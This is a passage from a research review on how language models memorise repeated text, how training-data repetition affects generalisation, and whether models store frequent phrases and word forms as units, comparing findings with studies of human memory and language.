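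Estimates of capacity differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on the two measurements above. Nguyen and colleagues estimate only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for their random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to a different set of small models and obtained 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure evidently depends on the model, the material and the length of training, but all these studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

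Lack of space cannot explain why the smaller Hubble models forgot some of the inserted passages. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.2 billion parameters could store 2.4 billion bits. The insertions contained less than 1.3 billion bits in total, even counting every copy separately, because each token from the models' vocabulary of about 50,000 contains at most 16 bits. But the passages had to compete with the rest of the smaller corpus, which was over 1,000 times as large as the insertions.

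Morris and colleagues observed this competition in models trained on web text from which they had removed all duplicates. As the training set grew, a model of a given size memorised less about each sample. With a large enough training set, the model completed training passages correctly no more often than unseen passages, so its correct completions came from general knowledge of language.

Models may also start to lose individual texts before they fill their capacity. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to compress a trained model by recording only what it needed to learn from a stronger one. Language models trained with an efficient balance of size and data compressed to about 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues note that modern models typically stop training far short of their capacity. When a model fails to memorise a text that appears a few times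 in a huge corpus, the cause is probably more often too little exposure than too little capacity.

### Why larger models need fewer copies

Greater capacity explains why a larger model can memorise more texts in total, but not why it needs fewer copies of each one. Larger models may need fewer copies because they have already learned more about language, and so have less to learn from any given passage. Nguyen and colleagues excluded this possibility by using sequences of random digits, which knowledge of language doesn't help a model predict.

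In one experiment, models trained on 100,000 sequences of 100 digits, some far more frequent than others, as words are in natural language. A sequence counted as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. Larger models still needed fewer presentations to memorise a sequence, so knowledge of language cannot be the whole explanation for their advantage.

The models also became faster at memorising as training went on. Rare sequences, which they tended to learn later, required fewer presentations than common ones. After the switch to a new set of sequences, the models started again at chance but improved much faster than they had at the beginning. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation, and they describe it with a power law:

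bits stored per presentation ∝ tᵝ

Here t is the training time so far, and β is about 2.3 for the 12-layer models. Doubling the training time would multiply the amount stored per presentation by about five. The exponent β was nearly the same for models of all sizes, but the larger models kept improving for longer.

Part of the explanation is that the attention layers learned during training to give each sequence a distinct internal signature, even sequences the model had never seen. The feed-forward layers then only had to link the signature to the next digit. When the researchers froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward layers on new sequences, models with clearer signatures learned better.

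After the switch, the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences from a single presentation. Huang and colleagues found that a much larger language model could recite only about five randomly ordered tokens after one exposure. The two results are compatible, because a sequence of 100 random digits contains about as much information as six random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. It is not yet clear how much of the difference between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Hubble models comes from meta-memorisation, because those models trained on real text and could also use their knowledge of language.

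### The spacing effect in people and models

People remember more when practice is spread out, which psychologists have known as the spacing effect since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work in the nineteenth century. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simulation, where it occurs because at least one of the widely spaced repetitions is always fairly recent, so its trace has had less time to fade.

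Recency can also explain the Hubble results. The model retained copies spread throughout training and lost those confined to the first quarter. But it did best with copies concentrated in the last quarter, so spreading them out was not an advantage in itself. Wei and colleagues tested the models as soon as training ended, which favours recent copies. A fair test of spacing would give every model the same amount of further training after the last copy.

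Recency is probably not the only reason people benefit from spacing, since the brain also responds less strongly to an immediate repeat. Something roughly similar happens in models. Training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If one copy has just raised p from 0.5 to 0.8, this factor is only 0.2 for an immediate repeat. If p has fallen back to 0.6 before the repeat, the factor is 0.4. The later copy produces a larger update, but part of that update only makes up for the fall in p, so this alone does not show which schedule is better.

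Experiments that change only the order of the training data suggest that spacing out repeats helps models predict new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models that had seen the same data the same number of times. When the repeats of each portion came one after another, loss on unseen text was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they were spread out. This result does not show that spacing improves verbatim recall.

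Review schedules designed for people can also reduce forgetting in language models. *Optimizing Human Learning* (Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2017) used two standard models of human memory to show that the best time to review an item depends on how likely the learner is to recall it at that moment. *When to Review* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that continue training on newer material. It schedules reviews with SuperMemo-2, a method for human learners, and measures how well the model remembers each text by how well it predicts that text. The scheduled reviews restored accuracy on older knowledge that ordinary continued training had lost. The tests covered questions about Wikipedia and computer code, so they measured usable knowledge rather than verbatim recall.

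*Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) found a spacing effect within a single prompt. A model recalled a list of facts better when other text separated the list from its repetition. But a model's parameters do not change while it reads a prompt, so this is weak evidence about training. The paper attributes the human spacing effect to the biology of memory and finds no obvious reason why models would share it.

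People and models differ in what happens between repetitions. A person's memories can fade or consolidate during a week without practice, but a model's parameters change only during training. The gap between two copies therefore matters only because of the other text the model trains on in between.

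## Do language models store frequent phrases as units, as people seem to?

Linguists have recently adapted some of the human experiments on phrases for language models. The results show that models learn a great deal about individual phrases, including which word order is more common. The more frequent a phrase is, the more it changes a model's internal representation of its words. It is less clear whether models store such phrases as units, and neither result explains how they recite long passages.

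### Word order in binomials

People order a new phrase such as "bishops and seamstresses" by general tendencies, and rely more on experience as a phrase becomes familiar. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, asked whether the same is true of language models. They tested eight models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3 with 70 billion, on the 594 binomials that Morgan and Levy had used in 2015. They gave each model the words "Next item:" and calculated how probable it made each order:

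preference = log [ P("A and B") / P("B and A") ]

They then checked whether this preference followed the order more common in print, the order the general tendencies favour, or both. In all eight models it followed the more common order, and did so more strongly for more frequent binomials. The general tendencies had no detectable effect, even though the list included rare phrases such as "alibis and excuses". A college-age speaker would have heard some of these only once, and people rely heavily on general tendencies for phrases that rare.

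The models may still have learned the tendencies. All 594 binomials occur in print, and Houghton and colleagues left new phrases for later work. A phrase that people rarely encounter can also be common in a model's training data. If it occurs once in 350 million words, it will occur about 2,900 times in a corpus of a trillion words. With a prior worth ten sightings, as in Morgan's simulations, the Bayesian formula then gives the general tendencies a weight of only 10 / 2,910, or 0.3%. A model could therefore have learned the tendencies perfectly and show almost no sign of them. This explanation works less well for GPT-2, which had a much smaller training corpus.

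Research on adjectives has come closer to testing new phrases. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box". In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia models, whose training data is public, for this preference on 9,396 pairs of adjectives from real sentences. The largest model gave the original order a higher probability in 91.7% of cases. Choosing the order that is more common in the training data matches the original in 86.8%, so most of the model's success could come from having seen the particular pair in training.

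Only 39 of the pairs never appeared in the training data, too few for a useful test. Jumelet and colleagues therefore tested versions of the models saved early in training on pairs they had not yet encountered in either order, and accuracy reached about 85%. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, removed every noun phrase with more than one modifier from a corpus before training models of three sizes on it. The models still favoured the orders that people prefer. Models can evidently learn general preferences about word order, so the models in the binomial study may have had such preferences too, outweighed by direct experience. However, adjective order may be easier to learn than binomial order.

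If models relied only on experience, they should reproduce the proportions in their training data, such as 63% "radio and television" to 37% "television and radio". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared the preferences of six open models with counts from large web corpora, using 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages (600 binomials). The models usually favoured the more common order, especially when it was much more common, but they matched the corpus proportions less well. For example, a model could correctly favour "radio and television" but give it 95% instead of 63%.

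The match varied by language. On a scale where zero means identical proportions, the best model differed from the corpus by 0.030 in Chinese and 0.111 in Arabic. Chinese is partly an easier test because many of its binomials almost always occur in one order, so a model that prefers the right order will also be close on the strength of that preference. The web corpora were not the models' own training data, which could account for some of the mismatch.

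Yang and colleagues found that the internal state of one of the models, Qwen3-4B, contains information about how strong the preference is. Using an average of about 12 of the state's 2,560 numbers, they could predict how fixed a binomial's order was (a correlation of 0.52). They tested this on binomials left out of the fitting, so the numbers must carry some general information about fixedness. When the researchers shifted the internal state along the direction they had found, the model's preferences became less extreme.

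None of these experiments shows whether a model stores a binomial as a unit, because the model could favour "bread and butter" just by predicting "butter" after "bread and". To look for units, researchers have to examine how the model represents the words inside a phrase.

### The "verb + up" study

In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) designed a language-model counterpart to the listening experiment in which people were slow to notice "up" in very common phrases. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, which it adjusts to fit the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that if a model stores "give up" as a unit, the numbers for "up" in that phrase should be less like those for "up" elsewhere.

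They took 1,000 sentences that use "up" as a preposition, as in "up the hill", and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's representations of "up" from those of 1,000 other words in the same sentences. They then applied the classifier to "up" in phrases such as "pick up", using at most 20 sentences per phrase, and recorded its confidence that the word was "up". They tested whether this confidence depended on the phrase's frequency and on its predictability, meaning how often "up" follows that verb. They did this at every layer, but their main analysis used the last one.

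Houghton and colleagues trained three of the models themselves, on 150 million tokens of text meant to resemble what people encounter. The fourth, OLMo-3 7B, had trained on a vast amount of web text. They tested 1,039 phrases on the small models and 4,081 on OLMo. In the table, a higher score means that the classifier was more confident, and the last two columns give the change when frequency or predictability rises by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale:

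| Model | Score for an average phrase | Effect of frequency | Effect of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 7.13 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| 350 million parameters | 6.46 | −0.71 | −0.23 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 8.21 | −0.74 | −0.14 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 8.25 | −1.00 | −2.72 |

In all four models, "up" was harder to recognise in more frequent phrases and in more predictable ones. To see how much harder, one can convert a score s into a probability:

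p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For an average phrase in OLMo, the classifier assigned a probability of 99.97% to "up" being present. For a phrase two standard deviations above average in both frequency and predictability, the fitted effects imply a probability of 68% in OLMo and 99.7% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. So a frequent phrase changes the representation of "up", but in the small models the word remains easy to identify. This fits a gradual strengthening of the phrase better than a complete fusion of its parts.

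Houghton and colleagues emphasise that their small models had no more data than a person, but they trained them for 20 epochs. Each model therefore processed 3 billion tokens, and a phrase that occurs 20 times in the corpus came up 400 times during training. This input was less varied than a person's and much more repetitive.

### Is the change only a change of meaning?

"Up" refers to a direction in "climb up" but not in "give up". If frequent phrases tend to be less literal, the classifier may have responded to a difference in meaning rather than to storage. Houghton and colleagues therefore trained new classifiers to recognise the letters "up" whatever they meant, by adding 1,000 different words that contain them, such as "cup" and "puppy", to the examples of "up".

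Frequency still lowered the classifier's confidence in all four models. Predictability lowered confidence in OLMo and the 350-million-parameter model, had no effect in the smallest model, and raised confidence in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

The control makes it less likely that differences in meaning explain the effect of frequency, but does not rule this out. Half of the examples of "up" were still prepositions, so the classifier could have relied partly on meaning. The test phrases were also unchanged, so any link between their frequency and their meaning remained. A stronger control would compare phrases that are equally literal but differ in frequency, such as a common and a rare verb of movement followed by "up".

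The researchers also tested Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the words. In the decoder, "up" was again harder to recognise in frequent and predictable phrases, even after the researchers allowed for how long the speaker took to say it. The encoder's last layer showed no clear effect of frequency or predictability, and the frequency effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Houghton and colleagues suggest that the encoder's later layers discard differences in sound that its earlier layers retain. However, the human experiment tested listening, and the encoder is the only part of these models that works from sound alone.

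### Words, names and idioms

Other studies have looked for units among words that a model reads in several pieces. Llama-2-7B, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a related meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) could usually recover such a word from the representation of its last token after three to five layers, but never recovered 23% of these words.

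Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that a model's internal state can lose information about individual tokens as the model combines them into a word. They trained classifiers to identify a token and its neighbours from that internal state. The classifiers became much less accurate within a few layers at the last token of a long word or a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. This is stronger evidence of a unit than the change in "up", which stayed recognisable in most phrases.

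Feucht and colleagues then used this fading to search for other units. They found whole expressions in Llama-3-8B, such as "thank you for your understanding". But the search missed nearly all of the known names and multi-token words in the text, and there is no definitive list of a model's units to check the results against.

Experiments that alter a model's computation also provide evidence about idioms. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was a slice of cake" in Gemma 2-2B. By layer 4, the idiom's representation was closer to that of "That was easy" than the altered sentence's was. Gomes then replaced parts of the model's computation for the idiom with the corresponding parts for the altered sentence, to find which parts the figurative meaning depended on. The necessary information passed between the idiom's tokens in the first three layers,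 before the figurative meaning appeared.

But usage-based linguists and their opponents agree that idioms have to be stored. They disagree about regular forms.

### Separating a word from its class

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for stored information about regular combinations. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb. If a model built its representation of the verb only from what it knows about "walk" and what it knows about verbs, adding those two parts together should reproduce the representation exactly. Anything left over would be specific to "walk" as a verb. They therefore divided the average representation of each word in each class as follows:

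representation = overall mean + item part + class part + interaction

The item part is what all uses of "walk" share, the class part is what all verbs share, and the interaction is the remainder. Real representations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but one invented number for each use is enough to show the method:

| | As a noun | As a verb | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 2 | 8 | 5 |
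| run | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. "Walk" is 1 below it and verbs are 2 above it, so the expected value for "walk" as a verb is 6 − 1 + 2 = 7. The actual value is 8, which leaves an interaction of 1.

The researchers first applied the method to small networks trained on artificial languages. Each language had 60 words, and every word occurred 24 times in each of four classes. In some of the languages, the word and its class affected the next token separately, and no combination had a special effect. Even when trained on these fully regular languages, 45% of the networks with a nonlinear step showed a measurable interaction between word and class, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks did not develop one.

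This does not show that the networks had stored regular combinations. The interaction made up a median of only 0.56% of the structure in the widest networks, and the nonlinear step can produce an interaction by itself. This step replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the word contributes −1 or 1 and the class also contributes −1 or 1. The four possible sums are −2, 0, 0 and 2, which become 0, 0, 0 and 2. No separate word and class effects can add up to that pattern, so an interaction appears even though the network has learned nothing about any particular combination. Houghton and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to the design of the network. Because every word occurred equally often in every class, the experiment could not test whether frequent combinations develop larger interactions.

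Interactions were larger in six pretrained models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The interaction made up 10% to 24% of the structure at the last layer for 78 words that can be nouns or verbs, and 5% to 9% for 49 nouns used as subjects or objects. After the researchers removed what all nouns share and what all verbs share, a classifier could tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses by what remained, with at least 90% accuracy. But real words are not fully regular. A "run" can be a series of wins or a flaw in a stocking, so it makes sense for a model to represent the noun and the verb differently.

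### Storage or sensitivity to context?

Language models adjust their representation of every word to its context, whether or not the word belongs to a familiar phrase. In the six pretrained models, context accounted for 56% to 72% of the variation in how a model represented a word. Houghton and colleagues assume in the "verb + up" study that a model that builds phrases from their parts would represent "up" the same way everywhere. Because context alone can change the representation, a change in "up" after a verb is not by itself evidence that a model stores the phrase.

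Houghton and colleagues reply that if context alone were responsible, the model's representation of "up" should change equally after every verb, whereas it changes more in frequent phrases. However, the effect of context could also depend on frequency. A model uses its representation of "up" to predict the next token, and it has been trained on far more examples of what follows "give up" than of what follows "hobble up". It may therefore have learned to adjust the representation more precisely in the common phrase, without retrieving "give up" as a unit.

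Whether this counts as storage depends partly on the definition. A learned adjustment to one phrase is knowledge about that phrase, and it increases with repetition, as entrenchment does. Houghton and colleagues describe storage as one end of a continuum, but Schmid distinguishes this gradual strengthening from chunking. The experiments with "up" are good evidence for strengthening but weak evidence for chunking.

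Interventions could provide better evidence. Researchers could copy the representation of "up" from "give up" into a sentence with a different verb and see whether the model continues as if it had read "give up". They could also add invented verbs followed by "up" to the training data a fixed number of times, as Wei and colleagues did with longer passages. A rare phrase and a frequent one could then have the same kind of meaning and differ only in frequency.

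### From short phrases to long passages

Even if models store "give up" as a unit, they may not recite a page of a novel the same way. "Give up" has two words and a binomial has three, while tests of verbatim recall usually require about 50 tokens. If a model stored a whole passage as one unit, activating that unit should bring back the rest of the passage. But the internal states that Huang and colleagues copied between models almost never brought back as many as four tokens. This suggests that a model recites a passage step by step, using the text it has already produced as a cue for what comes next.

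Phrases also repeat differently from passages. "Give up" occurs in many different sentences, whereas copies of a passage repeat the same words in the same context. Deduplication greatly reduces recitation of passages, but common phrases remain common because they also occur in texts that appear only once. A model could therefore have strong representations of thousands of phrases and still be unable to recite any of the training texts that contain them.

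Familiar phrases may make a passage easier to memorise. A model that already predicts "up" after "give" has one less token to learn, which may partly explain why Huang and colleagues found that models memorise ordinary passages more easily than shuffled ones. But the model also has to learn the order of the phrases, and if the passage is original, it can learn that order only from copies or close variants of the passage.

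## Which repetition helps a language model generalise, and which hurts?

Copies of a text help a model recite it, but they take up training that could have gone to other text. A few passes through a large corpus do almost no harm, while repeating a moderate amount of text hundreds of times can make a model worse at predicting everything else. Repeating a fact in different words usually makes it more useful, but only for the kinds of question the variation prepares the model for. Very frequent words also seem to have more influence on how models treat new words than on how people do.

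### The cost of exact copies

In 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on data in which 90% of the tokens were new and the other 10% came from a small set of repeated texts. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed no better on new text than one with 400 million. The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of copies. They suspected that in this range a model can still memorise the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity.

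A year later, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues repeated whole corpora instead of a small part. Up to about four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text, and further passes helped less and less.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the harm in compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. Repeated documents always made up 10% of the training tokens, and only the number of copies varied. A model might see 1% of the corpus ten times, or 0.01% of it 1,000 times. The copies were scattered randomly among the other documents, and the test text was not in the training data.

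At every model size, loss on new text was highest at an intermediate copy count. The peak was between 1.0% and 4.2% above the loss of a model trained without repetition. These increases look small, but loss falls so slowly with extra compute that they represent a lot of wasted training:

| Model size | Worst copy count | Amount of text repeated | Compute that gives the same loss without repetition |
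|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens | 81% |
| 344 million parameters | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens | 67% |

If the repeated documents had neither helped nor harmed the models, they would have wasted roughly 10% of the compute. They actually wasted 19% to 33%, so the copies must also have interfered with what the models learned from the other documents. These percentages are approximate because the conversion from loss to compute uses a curve fitted to six training runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model for each setting.

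The number of copies that did the most harm roughly halved each time the number of parameters doubled. If that trend continued, the number would be about seven for a model of 8 billion parameters and less than one above some 60 billion. A count below one is impossible, and Chudnovsky and colleagues do not treat their formula as an exact prediction for very large models. The trend also fits poorly with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that four passes over the data did little harm to models with several billion parameters.

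Smaller amounts of repetition may do no measurable harm. The passages inserted into the Hubble models' training data made up at most 0.08% of it, and Wei and colleagues found no decline in those models' general abilities.

### Why the harm peaks at an intermediate copy count

Chudnovsky and colleagues tested whether the peak depends on anything specific to language models by looking for it in linear regression. This simple statistical method predicts a number by multiplying each known feature of a case by a weight and adding the results. In their version, that number also depends on features left out of the regression.

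Suppose a learner predicts house prices from floor area, without knowing which houses have a view of a lake. One large lakeside house among 1,000 houses hardly affects its predictions. But if the same house appears 100 times, the learner attributes too much of the high price to size and overestimates the value of floor area. With 100 different large houses, some would have lake views and others wouldn't, so the errors would mostly cancel out.

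For a learner with a single visible feature, their formula reduces to roughly

expected error on new cases = H × [1 + (n + r²d) / (n + rd)²]

H is the variation that the hidden features cause, n is the number of examples that appear once, d is the number of repeated examples, and r is the number of copies of each. The numerator squares r because all copies of an example share the same chance variation.

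Suppose a training set has 1,000 places, and 900 of them hold examples that appear once. The fraction is 0.0010 if the other 100 places hold 100 different examples, 0.0019 if they hold ten examples ten times each, and 0.0109 if they hold one example 100 times. The amount of data is the same in all three cases, but the error from accidents is about 11 times as large in the last case as in the first.

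With one feature, the error only grows as the copies are concentrated on fewer examples. When the learner has many features, the error falls again at high copy counts. A tiny set of repeated examples can then distort only a few combinations of weights, and the learner can fit those examples without disturbing the rest. The most harmful set is large enough to affect many weights and repeated often enough to distort them badly. In simulations, learners with more features were hurt most by larger repeated sets, as larger language models were.

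The peak therefore does not require attention layers or any other special part of a language model, though it may have additional causes in language models. Once a model predicts a small set of texts almost perfectly, training on more copies barely changes its parameters, as with the repetitive filler in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

### Leaving time to forget

The gap between copies may explain why four passes through a corpus harm generalisation so little. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how much better a 100-million-parameter model predicted its training text than new text. The advantage was largest for text the model had seen about 150 million tokens earlier, and it shrank substantially as that gap grew from 1 to 5 billion tokens. When a full pass took 4 billion tokens, loss on new text fell as fast during the repeated passes as it did when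 training on new data, but it remained higher overall because the repeated data was less varied.

Chudnovsky and colleagues spread 155 copies of each document over about 6.9 billion tokens when training their largest model, so a copy appeared every 44 million tokens on average. If that model forgot at a similar rate, it still retained most of the document when the next copy appeared. In a second or third pass through a large corpus, each document repeats after a much longer gap.

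Zuo and colleagues also trained models on 800 million tokens of mathematics problems, mixed with varying amounts of web text. The more web text they added, the longer one pass took and the more passes the models could make before their accuracy on a mathematics test began to fall:

| Length of one pass | Accuracy peaked after |
|---|---|
| 0.85 billion tokens | about 30 passes |
| 0.95 billion tokens | about 125 passes |
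| 1.6 billion tokens | about 175 passes |

Lengthening the pass to 3.2 billion tokens made little further difference.

But the web text also made the training data more varied, so these results do not isolate the effect of the gap. Variety clearly mattered, because replacing pure mathematics with a mixture containing 6% web text improved accuracy greatly, although it lengthened the gap between copies by only 50 million tokens. The experiments also used small models and a single kind of test. Developers of larger models have nevertheless begun to repeat good data more often. Zuo and colleagues mention that the makers of OLMo 3 allow up to seven passes over some kinds of text, and that the makers of Microsoft's Phi-4 found benefits from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

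### Copies and paraphrases

Loss on new text is a poor measure of whether a model can use a particular fact. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models could answer questions about people's biographies if the training data worded them in varied ways, but could otherwise only recite them. Hubble tests this with larger models and ordinary web text. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword the inserted biographies and some of the inserted test questions, then trained models on the rewordings instead of exact copies.

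The models trained on reworded biographies could supply personal details in response to new prompts, so they had learned more than a fixed string. Their advantage on prompts that gave only a name showed up in the 8-billion-parameter model, for biographies that appeared many times. With few exposures, a model may not have stored the fact well enough for varied wording to matter.

Rewording did not help with the test questions, which came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model that had seen paraphrases of a question, with the answer, still failed to answer the original. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples in pretraining is too few to teach a model the task.

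Training on exact copies can even make a model worse at closely related questions. WinoGrande tests models on pairs of almost identical sentences with opposite answers. A typical pair would be "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large" (answer "trophy") and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large" (answer "suitcase"). Hubble models that had trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on entirely new sentences. A model that relies on the familiar wording will tend to give the answer it memorised for the first sentence, which is wrong for the second.

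Changing the format caused a similar problem. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data as multiple-choice questions and later tested the models on the same sentences in fill-in-the-blank form. The models did worse on these than on unseen questions, and their accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

Varied repetition prepares a model only for the kinds of use that the variants cover. In a companion paper to their study of biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li gave models a person's details and asked for the name. Even models trained on many rewordings almost always failed, because every biography put the name before the details. Shuffling the sentences taught the models to go from a name to any detail, but not from the details back to a name.

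Varying the wording of some facts can also help a model use other facts that appear in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave some of their invented people several differently worded biographies, the model became much better at answering questions about other people who had only one. It had apparently learned from the varied biographies to link details to names, and did this for the other people too. A model may therefore still be able to use the content of a text when a developer finds only one version of it in the corpus.

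### One frequent word or many different words?

Most linguists think that people extend a pattern according to its type frequency. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tested whether language models do the same, using the English endings -ity and -ness, which turn adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity ("availability"), and adjectives in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"). Adjectives in -ive and -ous are less consistent, as "sensitivity" and "attractiveness" show.

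The researchers chose GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, because its training corpus is public. They invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the corpus. They compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler programs trained on real words from the same corpus. One program derives rules from the endings that words share and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other, an exemplar model, chooses the ending whose stored examples are most similar overall to the new word. Each program had two versions, one counting each different word once and the other counting every occurrence.

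With -able and -ish, all the programs matched GPT-J equally well. They differed on the less consistent endings:

| Share of choices that matched GPT-J's | Adjectives in -ive | Adjectives in -ous |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, each word counted once | 65.8% | 65.7% |
| Rules, every occurrence counted | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| Exemplars, each word counted once | 62.2% | 61.0% |
| Exemplars, every occurrence counted | 68.8% | 70.3% |

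The exemplar model that counted every occurrence came closest to matching GPT-J. However, its lead over the corresponding rule model was not significant for -ive, and random guesses would have matched GPT-J about half the time.

The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the counts can lead to different choices. It could become "pepulativity" or "pepulativeness". The rule models chose -ity, because that is the usual ending after -tive. The exemplar models gave most weight to the most similar words, among them "manipulative":

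| Evidence in the corpus | For -ity | For -ness |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns from adjectives in -lative, each counted once | 88 | 27 |
| Nouns from "manipulative", each counted once | 1 | 1 |
| Nouns from "manipulative", every occurrence counted | 26 | 1,544 |

If each noun counts once, "manipulative" supports both endings equally and the other words favour -ity. If every occurrence counts, "manipulativeness" outweighs "manipulativity" by 59 to 1, which favours -ness for the new word. The exemplar model that counts each noun once predicted -ity, while the one that counts every occurrence predicted -ness, as did GPT-J.

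GPT-J evidently stored a lot about individual words. Across 48,995 real adjectives, it preferred the noun that was more common in its training data in 89.5% of cases. It was also more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones, even with perfectly regular endings such as -ish. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the model uses no rules, since the output of a rule should not depend on how common the word is. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model could store common regular forms and still use a general rule for the rest, as people may do with regular verbs.

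The comparison with people was more striking. Twenty-two native speakers chose between -ity and -ness for the same invented adjectives, and Hofmann and colleagues took the majority choice for each:

| Share of choices that matched people's | Adjectives in -ive | Adjectives in -ous |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, each word counted once | 76% | 64% |
| Exemplars, every occurrence counted | 70% | 52% |
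| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

The exemplar model that counted each word once described people best, which agrees with the earlier evidence that type frequency matters most to them. GPT-4's answers differed from people's more often than they matched. Part of the difference may arise because Hofmann and colleagues recruited only college graduates, while much of GPT-J's training data is informal writing from the web.

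People find a rare word such as "precancellation" more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. In a further test with real words, GPT-J gave rare words of this kind slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. But probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because a model often processes a long word as several tokens, and each token lowers the word's probability.

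GPT-J behaves like an exemplar learner that counts every occurrence of a word. Exemplar models of this kind usually predict people's behaviour worse than those that count each distinct word once. If other language models work the same way as GPT-J, thousands of copies of one word in the training data would change how a model treats similar new words.

GPT-J dates from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023, so newer models may differ. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek word endings, uses mainly rare words so that models cannot simply recall a form they have often seen. It also describes an earlier finding that models asked to inflect an invented word tend to give the form of a frequent real word instead. This finding is consistent with a strong effect of token frequency, but *MORFES* does not compare token frequency with type frequency. Repeating Hofmann and colleagues' experiment directly requires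 a model with public training data, such as OLMo 3.

### Learning from forms that never occur

Learners also have to find out which combinations to avoid. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" but not "the asleep cat", and "she made him laugh" but not "she laughed him". Children sometimes make mistakes like "she laughed him" and later stop, although adults rarely correct them.

Linguists have proposed two ways repetition could teach speakers that a form they never hear is wrong. According to statistical preemption, each time speakers hear "she made him laugh" where "she laughed him" would have meant the same thing, they become more certain that the second form is wrong. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, any use of "laugh", including "he laughed", is evidence against uses of the verb that never occur. Both depend on token frequency, but in preemption only a competing form with the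 same meaning has a special effect.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, concluded that language models learn by preemption. They tested 14 models on pairs such as "donated the books to the library" and "donated the library the books", and measured how much less predictable the unusual form was. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this difference correlated closely with people's preferences (0.79). It was also larger for verbs with one dominant alternative than for equally common verbs without one (2.36 against 0.91 bits per word).

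They then fine-tuned a small model, GPT-2, on sentences that changed the balance between the two forms:

| Fine-tuning data | Change in the difference, in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Usual form made three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms made equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form made three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Other verbs, with balanced data | +0.03 |

Extra examples of the usual form had a larger effect than extra examples of the unusual one, which Guo and colleagues interpret as support for preemption. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because GPT-2 already favoured the usual form, so fine-tuning on that form reinforced an existing preference, while fine-tuning on the unusual form had to overcome it. Oddly, making the unusual form three times as frequent changed the model less than making the two forms equally frequent.

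Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion, that models do not preempt. They tested adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid", which English speakers avoid placing before a noun, against near-synonyms such as "sleeping" and "frightened". They also invented adjectives of both kinds, including "asneld" and "blelming". The models chose between sentences like "The asneld cat purred" and "The cat that was asneld purred". The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Boyd and Goldberg:

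| Share of choices with the adjective before the noun | Familiar, like "asleep" | Familiar, like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |

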